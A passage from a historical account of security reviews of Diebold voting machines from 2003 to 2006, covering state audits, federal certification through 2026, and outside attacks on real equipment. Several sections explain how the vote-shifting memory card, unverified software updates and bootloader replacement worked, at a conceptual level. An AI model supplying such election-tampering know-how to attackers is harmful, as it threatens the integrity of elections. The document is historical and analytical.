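Ohio had more freedom because it was still preparing to replace its punch cards. Its secretary of state, Kenneth Blackwell, had previously approved electronic systems without closely examining their security, according to CityBeat, a Cincinnati newspaper. In 2003 he hired Compuware, a computer services company, to test machines from the four vendors that had qualified to supply the state: Diebold, ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. A second firm, InfoSENTRY, reviewed how the vendors and the state managed security.

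Compuware's *Direct Recording Electronic (DRE) Technical Security Assessment Report* (2003), dated November 21, describes tests on real equipment in a locked room at Ohio's computer center. The AccuVote-TS went through 95 tests: 30 on its source code, 18 on its hardware and operating system, and 47 in which testers used the machine. Compuware examined only the versions Ohio had approved, although some vendors had newer ones. It tested the transfer of ballot definitions from GEMS to the voting machine, but not GEMS itself.

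The reviewers had too little time to read all the code, so they read samples and drew conclusions about the rest. Sampling works for programming style, which tends to be similar throughout a program, but it is much less reliable for security, because one bad line in an unread file can undo the protection in all the others. Diebold passed the first code tests, but these checked for consistent names and a standard layout, which a program can have even if it uses the same secret key on every machine.

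Compuware used the same risk method as SAIC. It found significant security weaknesses that an attacker could use to disrupt an election or cast doubt on its result, and recommended a remedy for each. Compuware concluded that Ohio could deploy the machines securely if it carried out all the remedies first, but that counties would run a high risk of tampering and fraud if they went ahead without the general security measures. It also found that neither the state nor the counties had formal security standards for electronic voting machines.

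Compuware also wanted Ohio to test each new version of the software and to make vendors prove that they developed programs in an orderly way. It proposed measuring this with a standard scale, the Capability Maturity Model. Vendors would have a year to reach the second level, which covers basic project management, and three years to reach the third, which requires a documented process used across the whole company. These requirements would have addressed the Hopkins researchers' complaint about missing design documents and loosely controlled changes. They would not by themselves have made the code secure, since a company can follow an orderly process and still choose a bad design.

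Blackwell decided to seek an extension of the federal deadline for replacing punch cards, to give the manufacturers time for repairs. According to Government Technology, he promised not to put the machines before voters "until identified risks are corrected and system security is bolstered". He also said all four companies would fix the problems quickly. Ohio's review had a stronger effect than Maryland's, although Compuware's conclusion was arguably more favorable. Ohio could make the repairs a condition of using the machines, while Maryland had to make them as it installed the system.

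### The RABA red team

Maryland's Department of Legislative Services, which does research for the state's lawmakers, began its own review in the fall of 2003. It hired RABA Technologies, a security consulting firm. Michael Wertheimer, a cryptography specialist from the National Security Agency, led the firm's team, which had one week with the source code, six voting terminals and a GEMS server. On January 19, 2004, the team members acted as a red team, trying to defeat the system's security to expose its weaknesses to the state.

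SAIC had judged the chance of an attack mostly from documents, interviews and inspections. RABA attacked the system as Maryland planned to use it in the March primary, and found that several safeguards did not work:

- The locks on the terminals were identical, so a key to one machine opened the others. The locked compartment held the memory card with the votes.
- The team could guess the passwords that protected the smartcards, which again made it possible to forge them.
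- The terminals accepted software updates without checking where they came from, so someone who got into a machine could replace the voting program.
- The GEMS server lacked security patches, the repairs that Microsoft issues for known faults in its operating system. An intruder who reached the server could use a weakness that was already public.

These weaknesses were worse in combination. The lock was supposed to keep people away from the part of the machine where they could load new software, and the machine had no second check if the lock failed. Schwartz (2004) wrote in *Security Poor in Electronic Voting Machines, Study Warns*, his report on the findings, that corrupt insiders or determined outsiders could disrupt or even steal an election. The team also stressed that the machines counted votes correctly if nobody interfered with them.

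RABA criticized both earlier reviews. Its own review differed from the Hopkins study mainly in examining the equipment and procedures as well as the software, and it found weaknesses that SAIC had not reported publicly. RABA concluded in its *Trusted Agent Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System* that the system had "considerable security risks" that could cause moderate to severe disruption, but that Maryland could reduce each of them before the March primary. It thought the system would deserve voters' trust for that election if all the short-term fixes were in place. It wanted further measures before November, when the system would attract more attention, and eventually some use of paper receipts. It thought lasting security would require a pervasive rewrite of the software.

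Diebold did not repair the update mechanism. In 2006, Rubin and Felten asked about a flaw of this kind, which they at first believed no published study had found. According to The Brad Blog, Douglas Jones then pointed out that RABA had described the problem in January 2004. He thought Diebold's failure to act justified at least decertifying the machines.

### What Maryland fixed before the 2004 elections

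Bell wrote that the state board adopted "several, but not all" of RABA's measures in time for the primary and added others afterwards. It hired a chief information security officer and an outside security company, put encrypted passwords on supervisor cards, and trained everyone from board members to poll workers in security. It also added a check on who was sending results by modem and planned to test randomly chosen voting machines during the election.

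The board refused to install the missing Microsoft patches, arguing that they might interfere with the election software and crash the server. Instead it secured the servers physically, protected them with passwords and put tamper-evident tape over the disk drives. An untested patch can indeed break a working system shortly before an election. But tape and locks protect only against somebody in the room, and a county server could also receive results over telephone lines. RABA had endorsed the primary on the condition that Maryland made all the short-term fixes, but the board left at least one known weakness in place. In October 2004 the board's chief information officer, Pamela Woodside, assured voters of a safe and accurate count, and Nextgov ran the headline *Md. elections CIO says e-voting flaws ‘mitigated’* (2004).

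A group of voters and candidates had sued the board that April. They asked the court to withdraw certification until Diebold and the state had fixed the machines. When it was too late for that, they asked it to order the rest of RABA's measures and a paper ballot option. The National Federation of the Blind joined the case on the state's side to defend the machines' accessibility. At the hearing in August, the experts disagreed mainly about the standard a voting system should meet.

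Rubin testified that no paperless machine could protect the vote. He weakened his position by admitting that some of his early assumptions had been unrealistic and that he had not read the board's responses to the reviews. After working as an election judge, Maryland's name for a poll worker, he also no longer believed that voters could use homemade cards in a real election. Wertheimer compared voting to air traffic control and banking. He had asked how much an adversary would spend to change an election. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that criticized the ruling, he gave the system an "F" in security. But he accepted that the right level of protection was a policy choice, and he was not sure how many hackers RABA's measures would deter.

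The state's expert, Michael Shamos, who had examined voting systems for certification, argued that no voting system is immune to fraud, so officials have to weigh the likely attacks against the cost of stopping them. He thought the board's refusal to install the patches was reasonable, and that paper ballots were less secure than the machines. The judge found him the most credible expert and refused to intervene, and Maryland's highest court upheld the decision. The courts had to decide only whether the board had acted reasonably, not whether the software was well designed. SAIC and RABA had already given the state good reasons to think it was not.

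### How far procedures can compensate

Election officials and Diebold relied on defense in depth, a respectable security principle that a system should have several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Paper elections also use several protections, such as locked boxes, observers from rival parties and counts of the ballots issued.

The layers of security help only if they fail independently. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past a machine's lock and an independent one in ten chance of getting past the software's checks, the chance of beating both is one in a hundred. But if the software accepts anything from a person who has opened the lock, the chance is still one in ten. RABA found roughly this situation. In Maryland, the same company also wrote the program, loaded it and supplied most of the evidence that it was the right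 version.

Only some procedures can help correct a problem as well as detect it. Comparing the memory cards with the transmitted results can reveal a false total and supply the true one, provided the cards are accurate. Broken tamper tape shows that somebody may have opened a machine, but not what they did. Counting the signed voter cards reveals extra votes, but not which ones to remove or whether a program has moved votes between candidates.

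Before each election, officials cast test votes and checked the totals. SAIC recognized that a malicious program could work correctly during this test and then change its behavior on election day. Parallel testing, in which officials take a few randomly chosen machines out of service on election day, cast a known set of votes on them and check the results, is meant to catch such a program. In a 2006 study of vote verification for the Maryland board, Law, Norris and colleagues used the state's existing procedures, including parallel testing, as their baseline.

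Parallel testing is the best procedural safeguard against bad software, but it is less likely to catch fraud that affects few machines. If one machine in ten had been altered, a random test of ten machines would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one altered machine. If only one in a hundred had been altered, the chance would be under 10 percent. The test also fails if the software can detect it, for instance because testers vote at an unnaturally steady pace. Even if the test exposed fraud, a state without paper records of its votes could not correct the count.

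Procedures depend on thousands of temporary workers who may run one or two elections a year. After SAIC's review, Maryland planned to train 8,500 election workers and administrators. The state's September 2006 primary still went badly, and Route Fifty's *What happened in Maryland?* (2006) blamed unproven technology, inadequate training, human error and a lack of planning for foreseeable problems.

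The reviews therefore support a limited version of the state's argument. Procedures could make the voter attacks in the Hopkins report much harder and a particular election reasonably safe for a time. They could do little about a dishonest insider or a program that miscounted, so RABA treated its short-term fixes as a way to get through March and called for a rewrite. By March 6, 2006, Ehrlich's position had changed considerably. After a new review of Diebold's code in California, Ehrlich (2006) wrote to Burger that there were "legitimate issues" with holding any election without a paper ballot as a safeguard.

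## Official certification before and after Diebold, 1990 to 2026

The AccuVote-TS had passed official testing before Maryland and Ohio hired their own reviewers. SAIC assumed that the testing laboratories followed the federal standards, and Diebold cited those laboratories as a safeguard against a dishonest programmer. Both relied on a testing process that few outsiders had been able to examine.

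### Approval before 2007

The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, issued the first national standards for computerized voting systems in 1990 and a new version in 2002. Both were voluntary, though states could write them into law, and the federal government tested no machines itself. In the 1990s the National Association of State Election Directors set up a program to apply the standards. A board of its members approved private laboratories, known as independent testing authorities, to test the systems, and the association kept a list of those that passed.

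A vendor with a new system paid one of these laboratories to test it. Wyle, based in Alabama, mainly tested the machines and the programs inside them. Ciber, a Colorado computer services company, tested county software such as GEMS. Once a version was on the association's list, the vendor applied for approval in each state where it wanted to sell. Some states, such as Iowa, had their own examiners, and others relied mostly on the laboratory.

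The laboratories kept their reports confidential. A county that bought the machines knew that they had passed, but not what the testers had examined or criticized. The EFF noted that vendors funded the review and that critics regularly attacked its lack of transparency. Each laboratory had only a few voting-machine makers as customers and risked losing them to a competitor if it was strict. The laboratories therefore had little reason to look for problems outside the written standards, though this doesn't show that any of them passed a system it knew to be bad.

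A state examiner could catch a flaw that a laboratory had missed, as Jones did when he asked about the shared key in 1997. But the Iowa board's decisions applied only in Iowa, and the same key was still in the program when Georgia and Maryland bought it.

### What the laboratories tested

The laboratories mostly checked whether a system worked. They tested the hardware's durability, cast sets of votes and compared the totals, and read the source code to see whether it followed rules on names, comments and layout. RABA's team said that the laboratories did no security analysis.

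Testing of this kind can show that a machine adds correctly and will probably keep working through election day. It is much less useful against an attacker, because testers supply the inputs that the designers expected. Suppose a program fails only when a memory card contains a name longer than the program has room for. Testers could cast a million votes without triggering the failure because the county's software never produces such a card, but an attacker would try the long name first.

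The best-documented case is AccuBasic, a small programming language that Diebold created for short programs, stored on the memory cards, that printed reports when the polls opened and closed. California commissioned a review of these programs partly because the laboratories had not tested them thoroughly when examining the rest of the code. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reported 16 bugs in the part of the AccuVote-OS scanner that ran the programs. Some of these bugs could give an attacker control of the machine. They wrote that the bugs "would not be discovered by any amount of functionality testing" and that only a close reading of the source code could reveal them.

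The laboratories had less excuse for approving the design than for missing some of these bugs, which took specialists about four weeks to find. AccuBasic was interpreted code, meaning that the machine read instructions from the card and carried them out one by one. The 2002 federal standards generally prohibited interpreted code, and the laboratories could have seen the conflict by comparing the product with the rule. One good reason for such a rule is that a laboratory examining the program inside a machine cannot examine instructions that somebody will put on a card a year later. Wagner and colleagues concluded that either Diebold would have to remove AccuBasic or the standard would have to change.

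Kohno and colleagues had written in 2004 that any paperless system might have flaws like Diebold's, "despite any 'certification' it could have otherwise received". They had examined only Diebold's code, so this was more a judgment about the testing process than a finding about other vendors. Compuware's review for Ohio gave that judgment some support, since it found significant weaknesses in the machines of all four vendors it tested.

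### Uncertified software in California

If a vendor installs a version other than the certified one, the laboratory's tests and the state's approval no longer apply to the software voters are using.

In the fall of 2003, California officials learned that Alameda County had used Diebold software that the state had not approved. Kevin Shelley, the secretary of state, delayed approval of the new AccuVote-TSx and ordered an audit of the 17 counties that used Diebold equipment. In December the auditors reported that all 17 were running software the state had not certified. In three of them, some of the software had not passed federal testing either.

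Nobody outside the company had checked the unapproved versions, and the state had found out by accident that its counties were using them. A later version may well be safer than the approved one, since vendors change software to repair faults.

Early in 2004 Stephen Heller, who worked at Diebold's law firm, Jones Day, exposed memos in which the lawyers told the company that its use of uncertified software broke California law. Prosecutors later charged him for exposing them. The memos made it hard for Diebold to call the problem a misunderstanding about paperwork.

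On April 30, 2004, after equipment failures in the March primary, Shelley banned the AccuVote-TSx, which four counties had bought, from the November election. He also withdrew approval from the state's other touchscreens, but allowed counties to keep using them if they added a paper record or met 23 security conditions, including letting voters ask for a paper ballot. The ban went further than anything Maryland or Ohio had done. It was based on California's finding that Diebold was not keeping to the approved system, whereas Maryland's reviewers had found the approved system itself weak.

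Bev Harris and Jim March, an Alameda County resident, had already sued Diebold in November 2003 under California's False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue a contractor on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. They accused the company of giving the state false information about the security and reliability of its machines. Bill Lockyer, the state's attorney general, joined the case. Diebold settled late in 2004, agreeing to make certain reforms and pay $2.6 million, less than a twentieth of the value of its contract with Maryland. Because the company settled, no court ruled on whether it had deceived the state.

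### The patches in Georgia

Diebold also patched the software on Georgia's machines in the months before the November 2002 election because the machines had been freezing. Georgia officials later said the patch repaired the operating system, Windows CE, and not the program that counted votes. According to later reports, Cathy Cox, the secretary of state who had bought the machines, did not know about the patch until after the election.

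If the patch affected only Windows CE, it was less likely to change the count by accident. But the voting program relied on Windows CE to display and store everything, so a malicious change to the operating system could also have affected votes. In 2008 Stephen Spoonamore, the security specialist who had vouched for the unredacted SAIC report, said that Bob Urosevich had personally installed a patch in two Georgia counties in 2002, when he headed Diebold Election Systems, and that the patch did not fix the fault. Spoonamore presented this as evidence of fraud.

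Diebold patched the software on machines that were about to be used statewide, and the official responsible for the election apparently did not know. Nobody has shown that the patch altered a vote, and a recount could not determine whether it did because there were no paper ballots.

### Why certification slows repairs

Patches are a problem for any certification system that approves one version at a time. Wagner and colleagues estimated that Diebold could correct all the AccuBasic bugs in both of its machines in a few hours, since each correction involved only a couple of lines. But according to the Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), updates need additional review and testing, and officials treat a larger change as a new submission. State approval can then take weeks or months. One manufacturer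 complained that "no state does it the same way".

While counties wait for a fix to be approved, they can keep using software with a known flaw, install an unapproved version, or rely on locks and seals. California's counties had been using unapproved versions, perhaps without realizing it.

Reviewing repairs is sensible because a hurried fix can introduce a new fault, and an attacker could disguise malicious code as an urgent security update. But slow approval doesn't explain everything Diebold left unfixed. It kept the shared key for years after Jones's warning and allowed unchecked software updates for two years after RABA's, much longer than an ordinary review takes.

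### The Election Assistance Commission and Ciber

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency with four commissioners, and made it responsible for accrediting laboratories and certifying voting systems. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* describes this as the first time the federal government had offered these services to states. States could decline them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, would evaluate the laboratories and recommend qualified ones.

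The first commissioners of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) took office in 2003, but the full program did not start until January 2007. NIST's recommendations were not ready in the summer of 2006, so the EAC set up a temporary program to accredit the existing laboratories. According to the EAC's *Interim Accreditation*, laboratories in the temporary program could test only to the 2002 standards. The EAC accepted Wyle and SysTest, a Denver laboratory. Ciber also applied, but there were problems with its application.

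Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Drew (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*, published on January 4, that federal officials had temporarily barred Ciber from approving new machines. They had found that the lab was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. The officials discovered the problems in summer 2006 and returned for a second assessment that December.

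Ciber had replied to the EAC the day before the story appeared. According to The Brad Blog, Ciber said it had not scheduled quality reviews because its staff were a small group and "often just call each other down the hall for a meeting". The assessors had also found that some testing had not been done because of gaps in how Ciber and Wyle combined their work. Ciber answered that it had not been aware of an issue.

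New York soon stopped Ciber's testing, as Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing* reported. The state had hired Ciber in 2005, under a $3 million contract, to test machines that might replace its old lever machines at a cost of up to $200 million. The EAC at first declined to release its audit. Critics asked why the commission had told the public nothing before the November 2006 election, when many voters used systems that Ciber had tested. One critic told InternetNews, in *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*, that the EAC was too deferential to the voting-machine industry.

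Two of the commission's leaders had helped run the old certification system, which made the commission's silence look worse. Thomas Wilkey, its executive director, had chaired the state directors' certification board, and Donetta Davidson, its chair, had served on the same board. The Brad Blog, which campaigned against electronic voting, emphasized these ties. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few people in the country had experience certifying voting machines, but the officials now judging Ciber had accepted its work for years.

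On June 7, 2007, in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*, Wilkey (2007) asked the commissioners to end the review. Six days later, the Election Assistance Commission (2007) told the states in a letter that the main reason was Ciber's failure to report a change in key staff. The letter also mentioned "a number of nonconformities" found during the assessment and said the temporary program had already closed. The EAC therefore ended the case without deciding whether Ciber's earlier tests had been adequate. Missing records do not prove that a laboratory skipped a test, but they left states with no good way to find out.

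NIST recommended its first two laboratories, SysTest and iBeta, in January 2007. Hancock (2007), in *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission*, told the commissioners that the EAC would still make its own checks before accrediting the laboratories. The new arrangement gave the federal government much more control. The EAC now approves the laboratory's test plan before testing starts and reviews the report afterwards. *Integrating VVSG2.0 Protocols* (2026), a paper from the voting-machine maker Hart InterCivic, notes that the EAC also publishes detailed documents on each system's progress. The vendor still pays the laboratory, typically about $1 million for a new system.

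The EAC also now requires vendors to supply a trusted build at the end of certification, which is a copy of the approved software compiled under controlled conditions. The commission keeps this copy along with its hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Officials can calculate the hash of the software on a machine and check that the two match. Such a check would have exposed the versions used in California's 17 counties, if someone had carried it out. The EAC's *NOC 26-01* (2026), a policy notice, says that the agency also conducts field reviews to check that counties use systems as certified.

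The commission adopted its first standards, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 1.0), in 2005 but certified no system to them until early 2009, so no machine used in the 2008 presidential election had been federally certified to the new guidelines. By then, California had withdrawn its approval of Diebold's machines after its own review in 2007.

### The guidelines of 2021

The next major revision took much longer. The EAC needs three commissioners to adopt new guidelines, and it had fewer than three from December 2010 to January 2015 and again from March 2018 to February 2019. It therefore could not update its standards for about five of the sixteen years after 2005. In 2015, soon after regaining a quorum, it adopted a modest revision called VVSG 1.1, but no manufacturer ever submitted a system for certification under it.

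The commissioners adopted VVSG 2.0 on February 10, 2021. Its most important security rule is software independence, which means that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. A paperless AccuVote-TS could not pass, however good its code was. Under earlier standards, laboratories had to establish that the program was correct. VVSG 2.0 also requires the system to produce evidence that officials can check in case the program is wrong.

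Other rules address the kinds of weakness found in Diebold's machines. Systems must use public, well-tested encryption methods and verify their own software. An administrator must authorize updates, and critical operations require more than one proof of identity. Machines may not make wireless connections. None of these rules requires a vendor to publish its source code.

Laboratories check a new system against about 1,200 requirements, which can mean 6,000 to 8,000 tests. The first system to pass took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory work, roughly three years for one full-time employee. RABA's team had found serious flaws in the AccuVote-TS within a week. Laboratory testing takes longer partly because it must also cover accuracy, durability and access for disabled voters, but the difference still suggests that the number of tests is a poor measure of security. A team of attackers can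 look for weaknesses that the writers of the requirements did not think of.

Hart InterCivic applied in February 2023 and received the first certificate, for its Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025, more than four years after the guidelines came out. Smartmatic received one in November 2025. By October 2026 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) listed four systems certified under the guidelines: two versions of the Vanguard, Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1, and a system from VotingWorks (2026), the first open-source one to pass. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), which bought Diebold's election business in 2009, was still in testing, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test*. Liberty Vote, formerly Dominion, which acquired Diebold's voting products from ES&S in 2010, was also in testing or had at least applied.

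Federal approval is only the first stage. Some states require full federal certification, others accept tests by a federally accredited laboratory, and a few use no part of the federal program. Texas has its own panel of examiners and holds a public hearing. In April 2026 it became the sixth state to approve the Vanguard, according to Hart InterCivic. After state approval, a county has to fund the purchase. The Election Assistance Commission estimated that replacing all the country's voting equipment with VVSG 2.0 systems in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. It expected counties to replace more than half of their equipment between 2026 and 2032, though not always with systems that meet the new guidelines.

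Until then, most voters will use machines certified to the 2005 guidelines. Vendors can no longer submit new systems under those guidelines, but the EAC still accepts limited maintenance changes to systems already certified, which allows some repairs without making every county buy new equipment.

### The program in late 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14248, directing the EAC to change the guidelines so that voting systems would no longer record votes in barcodes. According to States United (2025), the order also required the commission to rescind all certifications based on earlier standards by September 21, 2025. On that date only one system had passed VVSG 2.0, so the order would have removed federal approval from practically all the equipment in use. In comments on a draft revision called VVSG 2.1, which States United published, state officials argued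 that the EAC had no lawful way to rescind the certifications.

The commission did not carry out the mass withdrawal. In December 2025, the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) still gave officials material to explain that older systems remained certified. In January 2026, a federal judge barred the agency from making the changes to the guidelines that the order demanded, according to Salon's *Federal judge issues latest defeat to Trump administration's election agenda* (2026). Litigation over the order was still pending in September 2026.

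By then the EAC had no commissioners. One resigned in April 2026, and on July 9 the White House forced out the other three. It said the president could remove officials who might not be "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. It relied on a June Supreme Court decision about his power to dismiss members of another commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) noted that earlier vacancies had delayed new guidelines and the accreditation of laboratories.

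Certification has continued because the commissioners had delegated it to the staff. The EAC approved the VotingWorks system in mid-September, more than two months after the removals and almost two years after the process began. Stella (2026) reported in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* on October 9 that the staff could still certify systems and distribute security grants, but could not adjust the certification requirements or hold public hearings. Barbara Simons, a computer scientist who has sat on the agency's board of advisors since 2008, told Stella that the guidelines were "frozen in time" until new commissioners arrived. The draft VVSG 2.1 cannot take effect until at least three new commissioners have taken office and voted for it.

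## Tests on real machines, 2005 to 2006

In 2003 Diebold dismissed the Hopkins report partly because the researchers had run the code on an ordinary computer and never attacked a voting machine. RABA attacked real machines in 2004, but Maryland had supplied them along with the source code. In 2005 and 2006 outsiders obtained Diebold equipment without the company's agreement, twice from county officials and once from a private owner, and used it to carry out attacks that most earlier reviewers had only described.

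### The mock election in Leon County

Ion Sancho ran elections in Leon County, Florida, where voters marked paper ballots and Diebold's AccuVote-OS scanners counted them. In January 2005 Black Box Voting, Bev Harris's campaign group, asked him to let its specialists test the system's security by trying to break into it, and he agreed. Herbert Thompson, a computer security researcher, and Harri Hursti, a Finnish programmer, tried to break in during three visits between February and May.

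Thompson changed vote totals on the county's GEMS computer. Sancho (2005), in *Black Box Voting Attempts to Penetrate The Leon County Florida Optical Scan*, wrote that someone with an employee's access could do this without leaving a physical record. He was relieved that nobody had broken in from outside over the telephone lines. But Hursti (2005), in *Critical Security Issues with Diebold Optical Scan Design*, wrote that he had noticed possible ways to break in by modem and had not tried them, so the county had less reason for relief than Sancho thought.

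The county's information officer at first believed he would have caught Thompson's change, because GEMS would no longer have matched the memory cards and the tapes that the scanners printed at the polling places. Hursti then showed that the cards and tapes could be falsified too. Each card held the ballot layout, the running vote totals and a short AccuBasic program that printed the reports. The cards should have carried only data, but they also carried this part of the scanner's software, which the county reloaded before every election. The scanner could not detect changes to the program. Guy Lancaster, the programmer who had maintained the company's website, had told a colleague in a 1999 memo that the scanner kept no checksum for the program.

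Hursti worked from manuals, some source code and a compiler that had been on Diebold's open server. He had no information about the part of the scanner that ran the card programs. On May 26 he defeated the scanner's security three times, each time with a different change to a card. He estimated that one person with mediocre technical skills, a few hundred dollars and a little inside access could do the same.

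Sancho held a fuller test on December 13, 2005. *The Hursti Hack and Its Importance to Our Nation* (Pynchon, 2006) gives the most detailed account. Susan Pynchon, an activist who campaigned for paper ballots, took part in the test. Sancho picked a scanner by drawing its serial number from a container. Hursti had altered one memory card that morning and waited outside the office behind a window while the others voted. The scanner first printed a zero tape, which is supposed to prove that the machine holds no votes before the polls open. Eight people then marked paper ballots that asked whether anyone could hack the system using the memory card. Two voted yes and six voted no, but the scanner reported seven yes votes and one no.

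Hursti had put votes on the card before the election, positive for one answer and negative for the other. The starting values follow from the totals:

| Answer | Votes on the card at the start | Ballots cast | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +5 | 2 | 7 |
| No | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The counters could not store negative numbers, but they returned to zero after passing their highest value, like a car's odometer. On a two-digit odometer, 95 acts as minus five, because six more miles bring it to 01. Because the two starting values cancelled out, the scanner reported the right number of ballots. The altered program on the card printed zeros on the zero tape, and the scanner did not independently check that the counters were at zero.

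Sancho's technician objected that a false tape proved little, since people already knew that a card could make the printer print anything. Sancho asked him to load the card into GEMS. The technician hesitated because he worried that Hursti might have put a virus on it. He agreed only because the county had decided that day to replace its Diebold equipment, at a cost of $1.2 million according to the news report *Sancho to scrap voting machines*. GEMS showed the same false totals, with no sign of a problem.

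The test showed that Diebold had put an unprotected program on a removable card. This was a serious design error but not evidence of intent to cheat, and it doesn't support Pynchon's conclusion that Diebold had planned a system that could alter results. The attacker needed access to a card before the election, and the paper ballots still showed the true result. A hand count would have quickly exposed the fraud, but somebody would have had to order one, and in Florida the scanner's printed report was the legal result.

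According to Florida Trend's *Prophet Without Honor?*, Diebold called Sancho's test "very foolish". Three days after the test, Caputo (2005) reported in *Voting machines won't be retested, state officials say* that Florida's acting secretary of state, David Mann, said he had confidence in the state's certification process and would not re-examine the machines for now.

### California's expert board and the Connecticut study

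California used the same type of scanner, and its secretary of state asked a board of computer scientists whether Hursti was right. The board answered on February 14, 2006, that his attack was "definitely real". Wagner and colleagues confirmed that he had needed no passwords, secret keys or access to GEMS. That fall, Diebold still called the attack a sham when it tried to stop HBO from showing a documentary about the test.

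The board had the source code that Hursti lacked. Three of its members and assistants read every line of the scanner's AccuBasic interpreter, the component that ran the card programs. They then checked their work with a commercial bug-finding tool, expecting nothing new, but its second warning pointed to a flaw all three had missed. They found 16 flaws in the scanner and 10 in the AccuVote-TSx touchscreen, whose interpreter was largely a translation of the same code. The board had no working voting machine, so it confirmed only one of the flaws, in a simulation on an ordinary computer.

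Several of these flaws were worse than anything Hursti had used. His false program could print whatever he liked, but it could not change votes while the machine was counting. An attacker who exploited the flaws in the interpreter could make the machine change the totals late in the day if the favored candidate was losing, and then erase the evidence. Correcting the flaws would not have stopped Hursti's attack, which relied on the card's design rather than a programming mistake.

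The board still thought that California could manage the risk. For the near term it recommended that:

- no one should ever be alone with a scanner's memory card, and counties should number the cards, seal them and record who had handled them;
- counties using the TSx should replace the secret key that came with it;
- counties should tightly control access to GEMS.

In the longer term, it recommended that Diebold fix the flaws, have independent experts check the fixes, and either protect the programs on the cards or stop storing programs there. Unlike the scanner, the TSx used a secret key to detect changes to a card, but this worked only in counties that had replaced the default key, which had been public since 2003.

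The board's advice on memory cards was sensible, but following it meant that election offices had to guard thousands of cards for as long as they remained in use. California's routine hand count of 1 percent of the ballots was a better safeguard for the scanner, because changing a card could not alter the paper ballots.

Hursti's method would fail if officials ran a practice election on the scanner at the polling place, because this would reset the counters and remove his hidden votes. Before the 2008 presidential election, researchers at the University of Connecticut found a way around such tests. *Tampering with Special Purpose Trusted Computing Devices*, by Kiayias, Michel and colleagues, describes a card program that checked the date and time so that it could report correct results during testing and false ones during the election. They recommended hand counts of randomly chosen ballots.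 Their study also weakens the case for secrecy, because they had no source code or documents from Diebold and worked out the scanner's behavior from the equipment and a publicly available AccuBasic compiler.

### The update mechanism in Emery County

Bruce Funk had run elections in Emery County, Utah, for 23 years when the county received 40 Diebold touchscreens in December 2005. Six failed their first tests. Some machines had old elections stored on them, and free memory varied widely, which made Funk suspect that they were not new. He contacted Black Box Voting, and in March 2006 Hursti came to examine a machine. Stoddard reports in *County clerk refuses to conduct election with Diebold machines* that Funk also drove two machines to Salt Lake City for a security company to test. The county commissioners knew nothing about this until one of them walked in on two women who had connected computers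 to the machines.

Hursti found that the AccuVote-TSx accepted new software from a memory card without checking who had made it. A card could replace three layers of software: the bootloader, a small program that runs when the machine is switched on; the operating system, Windows CE, which the bootloader loads; and Diebold's voting program, which Windows CE then starts. Diebold had built the feature so that its technicians could update machines easily, but anyone with a card, a few minutes alone with a machine and some knowledge of the system could use it. RABA had reported part of this problem in January 2004, and the older AccuVote-TS also had it.

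Black Box Voting gave the full findings to officials and selected experts, and published a redacted version on May 11, 2006. Michael Shamos, who had defended Maryland's machines in court two years earlier, called the vulnerability "the most severe security flaw ever discovered in a voting system" in Davey (2006), *New Fears of Security Risks in Electronic Voting Systems*. Avi Rubin said in Lemos (2006), *Diebold voting systems critically flawed*, that the flaws his own group had found now looked trivial.

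Computer scientists considered the flaw so serious because an attacker who replaced the bootloader would control all the software that ran after it, in that election and in later ones. A voter with a counterfeit card could cheat in only one election on one machine. The bootloader also installed updates, so a malicious one could report that it had installed a clean copy of the software without doing so. In a warning published by Princeton CITP, Rubin and Felten wrote that officials might have no way of telling whether a clever attacker had already tampered with a machine.

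This made it hard for states to respond. Pennsylvania was less than three weeks from a primary when Shamos heard of the flaw. The state threatened to decertify the machines unless Diebold explained itself, then ordered counties to reinstall the approved software and lock the machines away until the vote. Harris objected that no state was dealing with the bootloader, and that a compromised bootloader would survive reinstallation from a card. She was right about this limit, but reinstallation would still have removed a tampered voting program from any machine whose bootloader was intact.

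Shamos also warned against exaggerating the danger. He thought an attacker would need inside knowledge of the source code to change an election's result, and that states could work around the flaw for the time being. No one had found a machine that an attacker had altered.

The federal standards of 2002 required safeguards against changes to this kind of software, but the testing laboratories had passed the machines. Hall (2006) suggested in *Background on Recent DESI Vulnerabilities* that the laboratories might have exempted the code as ordinary commercial software, perhaps because Diebold had described it that way, or might have examined it and missed the violation. Outsiders could not find out which because the laboratories kept their methods secret.

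Funk lost his job over the test. State officials and Diebold said he had cost the county more than $40,000, because technicians had to reinstall the software and recertify the machines. He resigned orally at a special meeting on March 27 and changed his mind by the next morning, but officials told him the oral resignation was binding. The state had a reasonable complaint, since Funk had let outsiders work on election equipment partly unsupervised and had never called the state's help desk. "We don't know what they did to the machines," one official said, according to KSL's *Emery County Voting Machines Must Be Recertified*. That concern also supported Hursti's point that if a short unsupervised visit by known people made the machines unfit for use, so did any unsupervised visit by a technician, a mover or a poll worker, and those visits happened all the time.

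### The Princeton study

Princeton researchers Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) published *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* on September 13, along with a video of the attacks. They had obtained their AccuVote-TS from a private party whom they did not name. It came with a 2002 version of the voting program that the state election directors' association had approved. In that November's election, 385 counties, which together had more than a tenth of the country's registered voters, used this model or the TSx.

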